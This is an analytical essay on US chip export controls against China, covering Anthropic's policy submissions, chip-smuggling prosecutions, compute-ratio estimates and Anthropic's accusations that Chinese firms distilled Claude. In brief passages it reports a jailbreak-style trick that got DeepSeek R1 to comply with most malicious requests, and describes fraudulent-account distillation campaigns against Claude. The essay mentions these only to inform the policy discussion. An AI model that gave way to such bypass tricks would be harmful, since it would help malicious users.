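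A footnote to the essay adds that the goal is to prevent military dominance and that everyone should benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries. He told ChinaTalk that an American company could do both by keeping the model on its own computers and renting out access over the internet. Chinese scientists could then use it to develop cancer drugs, while the company blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or tracking nuclear submarines. In the long run he wanted some form of international governance of AI, which the United States would negotiate from a position of strength.

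These are real concessions, and they set him apart from people who simply want China to lose. But he was offering access on American terms. Asked about Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centers, Amodei said this worried him less than chip sales because the owner can cut them off instantly, though he thought the government would eventually have to stop it on a large scale. Beijing can also see that its access could be withdrawn at any moment, which gives it a strong reason to build its own models, however generous the supplier is at the start.

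### The March and April submissions

In its March 6 response to a White House request for ideas on an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) put government testing of AI models ahead of chip controls. In Anthropic's own tests, R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, though Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the part of the Commerce Department that tested models for such risks. It also wanted the law to require companies to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them.

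In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to help build 50 gigawatts of new power supply for AI by 2027 and to put AI into federal work wherever employees handle text, images or other data. It also asked for better security at AI companies, since the theft of a single leading model could undo much of what the chip controls achieved. Anthropic presented both the added safeguards and the faster growth as ways to keep America dominant.

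Anthropic made four requests on chips: control the H20, require anti-smuggling agreements with risky countries that wanted very large data centers, lower the limit on small unlicensed orders, and give BIS more money for enforcement. By the end of April the H20 required a license, though this does not show that Anthropic's request had any effect. Anthropic's April 29 comment on the diffusion rule repeated the other three requests with some changes.

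The agreements concerned the rule's middle tier. Before a country at high risk of smuggling could host a data center with more than 50,000 American chips, its government would have to align its export rules with Washington's, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April Anthropic added that these governments should also act against people in China using the chips remotely. It also proposed letting countries with good data center security move up a tier and buy more chips, which would have given them looser rules than the Biden administration had written.

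The diffusion rule also let buyers in the middle tier order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license. These orders did not count toward the national caps. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post that summarizes the April comment, warns that smugglers could place several orders just under the limit. Thirty such orders would total about 50,000 chips, equal to a country's cap through 2027. Anthropic left the new limit to the officials who review export customers and did not say how much more money BIS should get.

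Anthropic's evidence that the controls had already worked is mixed. The company cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by about two-thirds each year. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before BIS issued its first rule on AI chips in October 2022, so something else must explain at least the start of it.

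The blog post also claims that chip restrictions force companies like DeepSeek to use two to four times as much power for the same results. The figures come from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom the longer submission quotes. Liang did call the chip embargo his main constraint. But his figures were for computing power, and he reached the fourfold figure by adding the effect of less efficient use of data, which a shortage of chips does not cause. By contrast, Amodei's January essay said that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than American companies. Both accounts can be true if chips limited what DeepSeek could do next more than what it had already done, but Anthropic did not explain this.

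Part of the April comment is about industrial policy. Anthropic pointed out that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that China had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, which Americans had first developed. It feared that cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw AI data centers abroad too, and argued that the rule's caps would keep them in America. A researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued nearly the opposite in a comment on the same rule, saying that the United States would stay ahead by spreading its models around the world, because developers learn from how people everywhere use them.

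Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to keep the AI Diffusion Rule in force while making any changes, arguing that Chinese companies would use a delay to stockpile chips. BIS abandoned the rule two weeks later but tightened other controls on advanced chips the same day, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### Nvidia's reply and the smuggling cases

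The blog post described smugglers "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". (GPUs are graphics processors, from which Nvidia's AI chips developed.) According to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025), Nvidia responded that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest and that smuggling through shell companies was well documented.

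Both smuggling stories are true, but neither involved AI chips. In November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into Zhuhai with 202 processors and nine phones hidden in a false belly, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China*. Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* reports that the processors were Intel's Alder Lake chips, which are used in ordinary personal computers.

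In April 2023, customs officers found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards in a car that its driver had declared empty (Hong Kong Customs 2023). PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identifies the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for $160. At that price, all 70 would cost about half as much as one H100. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* points out that Nvidia was wrong to suggest that Anthropic had made up the smuggling stories. But Nvidia was right that the stories are not evidence of how AI servers reach China.

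The longer submission contains two more serious-looking cases. In one, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million between 2020 and 2023. The chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they cannot have been advanced AI chips.

The other case concerns servers that went through Singapore. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors there had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the prosecutors had not alleged this. The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) reports that they charged three men with deceiving Dell and Super Micro about where the servers would end up, and that the Singapore press connected the case with DeepSeek. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*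 (2025) records the responsible minister saying that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he would not speculate about where they went next.

The defendants in the Singapore case are alleged to have rerouted servers to China, according to Hess (2026) in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. If true, this would support Anthropic's general point, though not its mention of DeepSeek. One defendant, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offenses, according to Tan (2026) in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*. Those charges concern 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

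Better evidence came from American courts after Anthropic's submission. In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme was therefore under way when Nvidia mocked Anthropic's claim that chips had been smuggled alongside live lobsters.

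A much larger case involves Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in American AI technology to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In the indictment, prosecutors accuse him of helping to set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites several smuggling cases and argues that the allegations undermine Nvidia's chief executive.

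Smugglers do move large, heavy and sensitive electronics, mostly by using false paperwork and companies that look legitimate. Amodei thought they could hide $1 billion worth of goods but would find it hard to hide $10 billion worth. If the Super Micro charges are accurate, a single network handled $2.5 billion worth, and began doing so more than a year before he wrote.

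## How much computing power the controls withhold

Amodei expected smuggling to stay limited and Chinese chipmakers to stay far behind. The value of the controls depends on whether he was right. Alexander's figures on this come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP). It appeared while the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip for China with half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. Trump decided against those sales a month later.

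### From chip production to a ratio

IFP compares computing power, so it converts every chip into B300s using TPP, the processing score in the export rules. One B300 equals about 3.8 H100s. The calculation for 2026 has four steps:

1. Estimate American output. From Nvidia's sales and prices, IFP works out that the company made the equivalent of 2.31 million B300s in 2025, and it projects 4.34 million for 2026. Nvidia uses 63% of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need, so dividing by 0.63 brings in Google, Amazon and the rest. The total is 6.89 million.
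2. Assign 75% of these chips, or 5.17 million, to American buyers and the rest to buyers in partner countries.
3. Estimate Chinese output. IFP averages two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and adds half as much again for other Chinese designers, which makes 167,000.
4. Add any American chips that China buys or smuggles, then divide the American total by the Chinese one.

If China gets no American chips at all, the result is 5.17 million ÷ 167,000, or 31.

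IFP bases its smuggling estimate on a figure from the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, about 4% of that year's American output by computing power. The same share in 2026 would equal 276,000 B300s, more than China's own production. Adding them raises China's total to 443,000 and lowers the American advantage to 11.7. If factories are already at full capacity, each smuggled chip also leaves one fewer for other buyers, and the advantage falls to 11.2.

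Legal sales could matter far more. In IFP's middle scenario, Chinese companies stockpile B30As and take 45% of Nvidia's planned output, equivalent to about 1.95 million B300s. China would then have the equivalent of 2.12 million B300s, and the advantage would be 2.4 or 1.7.

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage if factories can expand | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
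| No exports, smuggling continues | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A exports, conservative | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30A exports, middle case | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Exports by all US chip companies, aggressive | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

The figures in Astral Codex Ten therefore match the report, apart from some rounding. The 31 is exact, the 10 is slightly low, and "about 2" is between the two middle-case results. Alexander's complaint about cutting a 30-fold advantage to 1.7 is less fair, because it compares a world without smuggling to one with very large sales. Given the smuggling that actually happens, the advantage would fall from between 11 and 12 to about 2. By his own rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, those sales would shorten the lead by nine to eighteen months.

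Washington then approved a different chip, the H200, with a cap on sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap at 890,000 chips and calculates that selling that many would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The rise would be about 140% on IFP's figures, so IAPS must expect much lower Chinese production. China would gain a lot either way, but 890,000 H200s have only as much processing power as about 235,000 B300s. They would reduce the American advantage from 11.7 to about 7.6, which by Alexander's rule would shorten the American lead by two to four months.

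Most of those chips have not arrived. BIS approved licenses for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to sell, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Beijing has also held back most H200s, so 2026 has looked more like IFP's smuggling scenario than any of its export scenarios.

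### How far the ratio could move

The figure of 31 depends on the numerical precision assumed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers as well as 8-bit ones, while the older H100 and H200 cannot use the 4-bit format. Calculating with 4-bit numbers is up to three times faster but less precise. IFP's follow-up report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), puts the American advantage without exports or smuggling at 21-fold if American developers stick to 8 bits and 49-fold if they get the full benefit of 4. Industry experts told IFP that nobody was yet training models in a way that captured the extra speed, so 21 was the more realistic figure at the time.

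Estimates of Chinese output have also gone up. In a 2026 report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million chips that year, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. IFP had estimated the equivalent of about 630,000 for all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, compared with IFP's estimate of about 16 million. Applying IFP's method to both Epoch AI figures gives a roughly 21-fold advantage before any smuggling.

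All these ratios cover chips made in a single year. Developers also train on chips they already own, and the American advantage in those chips is smaller. IFP put it at about fivefold in late 2025, while Alexander uses tenfold.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire used the two companies' published plans and multiplied each chip's processing score by the number of those chips he expected the company to make.

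The 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's generous case for Huawei, which assumes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Those are twice his central estimates, which already matched the high end of public forecasts. His central case gives Huawei less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic did not mention that it was using the generous case, which made its argument look weaker than McGuire's data allowed. The generous case was the better forecast for 2026, since Epoch AI's estimate for that year is just under 4%, with a range that goes up to 6%.

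McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, is not neutral. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) lists him among 15 signatories of a letter asking prosecutors to find out what Nvidia knew about smuggling. His percentages compare only one company's yearly production with another's, leaving out Google and Amazon on the American side and every other chip designer on the Chinese side. They also don't account for where Nvidia's chips end up, so they are a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers can use.

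Anthropic's other figure does concern access. Anthropic cites "one study" as estimating that the United States will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. The closest match is IFP's 11.2 to 11.7, but those numbers are for a ban on exports with smuggling continuing at its usual rate. If IFP was the source, a crackdown that ended smuggling would bring the advantage closer to 31.

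### Smuggling since Amodei's forecast

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each probably handles, which gives 700,000. Both involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but it would not rule out 10% or 80%.

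Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. The larger, the Super Micro case, involves computing power equal to about 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors say most of the $2.5 billion of servers in that case reached China, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there.

The other case is Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the remaining 50,000 are. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. In November 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

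In January 2025 Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Figures from the Super Micro case imply a price of about $18,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At that price, the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost about $12 billion, including more than $8 billion in 2025 alone. So smuggling probably reached the scale that he thought would be difficult. He was right that it would attract attention, though investigators caught up with the biggest alleged schemes only after many of the chips had gone. His claim about $100 billion, the largest amount he considered, has not been tested.

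The same data give a rough idea of the uncertainty in IFP's ratio. Epoch AI's range for 2025 runs from about 1.5% to 10% of that year's American output. Applied to 2026, those shares would give a ratio of American advantage from 19 to 6. Even the median would matter to a single developer, since 660,000 H100s is about as much compute as xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had at the time.

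### Rented chips abroad

IFP counts chips by who buys them, so a chip in a Malaysian data center counts toward the share held by America's partners, even if a Chinese company trains its models on it. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, which was legal then. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of the partners' share in 2026, they would have twice the compute that Chinese-made chips alone would give them, and the advantage would fall from 31-fold to 15-fold.

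Nobody has a good figure for how much US compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China owns less than 5% as much compute as the US in 2026, but notes that rented compute had no per-customer limit, unlike H200 purchases.

Some Chinese companies may have bought the chips outright. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June how they could have done so (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). The Biden administration had made its ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries part of the diffusion rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells. BIS stated on May 31, 2026, that such sales need a license. Feith did not know how many chips had already been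 shipped and asked Congress to find out.

The November 2026 rule on remote access covers the rental route, but it is too new for anyone to tell whether it works.

### Doing more with fewer chips

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to use them efficiently. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted after the October 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more copies of open AI software to build on, an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers. The study doesn't show that the controls caused these changes, only that they happened together, and interest in more efficient models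 was growing everywhere in those years.

Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Alexander doubts that Chinese models are any more efficient than American ones, since researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could. He says that people who think scarcity makes China stronger would not welcome safety rules strict enough to make American companies equally short of chips.

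The advocates have the stronger argument here. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and an American developer who adopts one can apply it to far more chips. Efficiency gains do make the controls less useful for a different purpose, keeping China below a fixed level of ability, because reaching that level takes fewer chips every year.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

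The argument that the controls defeat themselves goes like this:

1. Chinese AI companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips than Huawei's.
2. When they cannot, their money goes to Huawei and other Chinese designers.
3. Their engineers also find the faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei then fixes.
4. China therefore learns to make good AI chips sooner than it otherwise would.
5. After that, the United States has lost both the market and the means of control.

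Market figures seem to support it, but market share is a poor measure of what China can produce, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia leaves even if Huawei's output stays the same. Forkast reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" China to Huawei. Bernstein, a research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to meet 55% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2027, up from 17% in 2023. Morgan Stanley forecasts 86% by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

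The usual reply is that Beijing began building its own chip industry years before the controls. Anthropic points to the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund, which both predate them. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. This is good evidence that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have sped up the effort. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that American restrictions did spur Chinese substitutes.

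The third step also has some support. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could improve Huawei's software much as American ones have improved Nvidia's. Huawei's software is still far behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia. IFP concedes in a footnote that a complete ban might push more Huawei chips towards expert users like DeepSeek, but thinks this is happening anyway.

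A stronger reply is that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra orders cannot do much to raise output that is limited by supplies. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, and China makes very little of it. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

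That reply depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Banning chip exports to China raises demand for Chinese chips, and the equipment controls stop Chinese factories from meeting that demand. If the factories can get the equipment anyway, the chip ban starts to help Huawei. Feith told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese companies were still selling China much of what it needs, and IFP wants to stop all sales of one important type of lithography machine that China can still buy.

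Advocates also misjudged Beijing. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected such restrictions to be brief or limited if Beijing cared about falling further behind. Yet in November 2026 large numbers of H200s were reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage to help its own industry. That makes a lasting effort at self-sufficiency more likely, but also means American sales would not have prevented one. Just Security, a law and policy site, reaches a similar view on different grounds, noting that Huawei is working to run software written for Nvidia's chips on other hardware.

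How long the controls help depends on the danger they are meant to prevent. In a scenario optimistic for China, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026. The controls could therefore keep China from overtaking the United States for the rest of the decade, but they would delay by a few years the point at which China has as much compute as American companies had when they built a particular model.

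### The gap between the best models

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. The estimate is vague, and the company calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic also has reasons to estimate high or low, since a large lead makes its products look better and a small one makes the case for tighter rules more urgent. Chinese companies have since released newer models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

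Earlier estimates were similar. Amodei estimated seven to ten months in January 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimated about six later that year. These are rough judgments of slightly different things, but they give no sign that the lead grew much while American companies were adding compute far faster than Chinese ones.

The American lead over Chinese models is also shorter than one would expect from the compute figures. By Alexander's rule of thumb, a fivefold advantage in existing compute should give a lead of about 8 to 17 months, and a tenfold advantage 12 to 24 months. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies make up the difference with smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so closing those routes would widen the lead. Compute may instead matter less than the advocates think, or matter less once one country has shown the other what works. If the November rule really cuts off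 rented chips and Chinese models stay just as close in 2027, Anthropic's explanation will be harder to believe.

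## Anthropic's position since September 2025

When Amodei wrote about DeepSeek in January 2025, he took no position on reports that the company had distilled Western models, and he accepted its account of how it trained V3. Eighteen months later, Anthropic blamed distillation for the loss of about half the lead that American companies should have had. By then it had also stopped serving Chinese-owned customers and was asking the US government to protect American models as well as chips.

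### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had long barred customers in China from using Claude, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the bar to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another region it does not serve, wherever that organization operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that authorities in those regions can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what their employees prefer. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason, its worry that these companies would distill Claude and compete around the world with American and allied companies.

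The ban took effect immediately and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first such limit by an American AI company. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, though Semafor does not say what period this estimate covers. Anthropic bears the cost of this policy itself, whereas Nvidia bears most of the cost of chip controls. In December, Chhabra (2025), who runs Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that no other frontier developer had adopted such a ban.

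The ban is hard to reconcile with the filtered access for Chinese scientists that Amodei described to ChinaTalk in early 2025. He was talking about future models, but Anthropic can't offer such access while it refuses Chinese customers.

### Amodei at Davos

On January 20, 2026, five days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). He argued that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and that the heads of Chinese AI companies blamed the embargo for holding them back. Their complaints are decent evidence that the controls work, although executives of lagging companies have a reason to blame a chip shortage.

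Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons is a bad one, because a country that buys a nuclear weapon gains an ability it lacked, while the H200 would add to the computing power Chinese developers already had. By IFP's figures and Alexander's rule of thumb, selling China the full permitted number would shorten the American lead by two to four months. Someone who thinks the next few years are decisive could reasonably oppose the sales, but the harm is much smaller than the comparison implies.

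He also played down DeepSeek's R1, saying its developers had optimized it for a limited list of tests and that American models were far better. If Chinese models are generally weaker than their test scores indicate, the American lead is longer than it appears, and tightening the controls is less urgent.

### The distillation accusations

A month later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for each company.

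| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | reasoning, grading of answers, ways around censored topics | shared payment methods, metadata traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 20% | coding, use of software tools, computer vision | metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
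| MiniMax | over 13 million | almost 80% | coding, use of software tools | metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for training a reasoning model. In others, DeepSeek gave Claude a scoring guide and had it grade answers, so that the grades could be used in another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

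The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent large numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two when it counted. It says other companies saw the same actors in some cases, but it did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

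Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies. China's Commerce Ministry answered a later American accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes the reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The argument that distillation is common has some force. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Distillation through fake accounts is harder to defend, but in May Anthropic suggested that Congress clarify that it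 is illegal, so existing law evidently leaves some doubt.

Anthropic argued that the campaigns to copy Claude strengthened the case for chip controls. People had taken fast Chinese progress as proof that good engineers could manage without the best chips, but that progress proves much less if the engineers were copying Claude. The argument is fair for MiniMax and Moonshot. It is weaker for DeepSeek, because 150,000 exchanges are weak evidence that its models depend on Claude, though it may have copied other American models too.

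Anthropic also argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls restrict it as well. This argument is less convincing, because Anthropic's main complaint is that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities at a fraction of the usual cost. A chip shortage should therefore hinder distillation less than ordinary training, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to distill.

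In July Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that American models were six to nine months ahead on average, and that the lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The longer lead is about what Alexander's rule of thumb predicts from the American advantage in chips, so distillation could explain why the actual lead is shorter. But nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without American models to copy, so the higher figure is a judgment, and it comes from a company that wants action against distillation.

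Chhabra added that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts a week for involvement in distillation. In February it had counted 24,000 in total. Either distillation had grown sharply in five months or the two figures measure different things. His estimate of the lead was also soon outdated, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above most models from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

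### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its fullest statement on China on May 14, 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic was gentler toward the administration than Amodei had been at Davos. It praised the administration's plans to export American AI and credited the last three presidencies for the chip controls.

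The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the good one, Washington has cut off the smuggled and rented chips and acted against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American companies release in 2028. American AI runs most of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a few autocracies. The lead deters aggression, attracts allies and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI rules and trade.

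In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers in much of the world on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet part of its own demand. Chinese military hackers have got further into American infrastructure.

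In its introduction, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind, which is about the gap that Anthropic estimated for May 2026. The scenario differs from today because both countries' models are much more powerful and China uses its own better. Chip controls can slow China's adoption of AI by limiting how many copies of a model its companies can run, but they don't make American companies or agencies adopt AI any faster.

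Both scenarios depend on what the US government decides. Anthropic does not describe a future in which the United States tightens its rules and Chinese models stay close anyway, although by its own account a large advantage in chips had so far produced a lead of only several months. Nor does it describe one in which China refuses American chips to build up its own industry, or one in which the two governments agree on limits while roughly level. The paper argues persuasively that the good scenario would be better for the United States, but its case that tighter controls would bring that scenario about is much weaker.

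In one paper, Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race because the word suggests a finish line after which one country has won for good. Yet elsewhere in the paper, it refers to a race for compute and says the chance to lock in a lead may not last long.

### Close competition and caution

Anthropic argues that if Chinese models match American ones or are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei had made much the same argument to ChinaTalk, but not in his op-ed or his essay on DeepSeek.

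The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gives no example of a company that skipped a test because of a Chinese rival. American companies' closest competitors are usually other American companies, and several of them are still racing at the frontier in the good scenario. No one in that scenario slows down, either. The lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, while American companies keep releasing much stronger models and the economy grows at an unprecedented rate.

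Anthropic's evidence that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous is a comparison of safety practices:

- Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, used a common trick for getting around safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.
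- An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 found that it refused requests about such weapons far less often than the leading American models did.

These are large differences, and Anthropic is right that publishing a model's weights makes them worse, because anyone can then remove any safeguards it has. But the results for the two models measure only how well they resist misuse by users. They don't measure whether a developer can keep control of its own models, which is the other half of the AI safety problem, and the incident that alarmed Amodei most in 2026 happened at an American company. A publication count is also a weak guide to what companies test in private.

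Anthropic also observed in the paper that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. That same month, Amodei denied that Anthropic had lobbied to ban open-weight models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*).

### What Anthropic asked for

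The May paper recommends that policymakers tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, deal with smuggling and foreign data centers, and spend more on enforcement. It also recommends punishing distillation by Chinese companies and helping American developers share information about it. Finally, it recommends promoting American AI abroad so that American companies win those markets before Chinese suppliers do.

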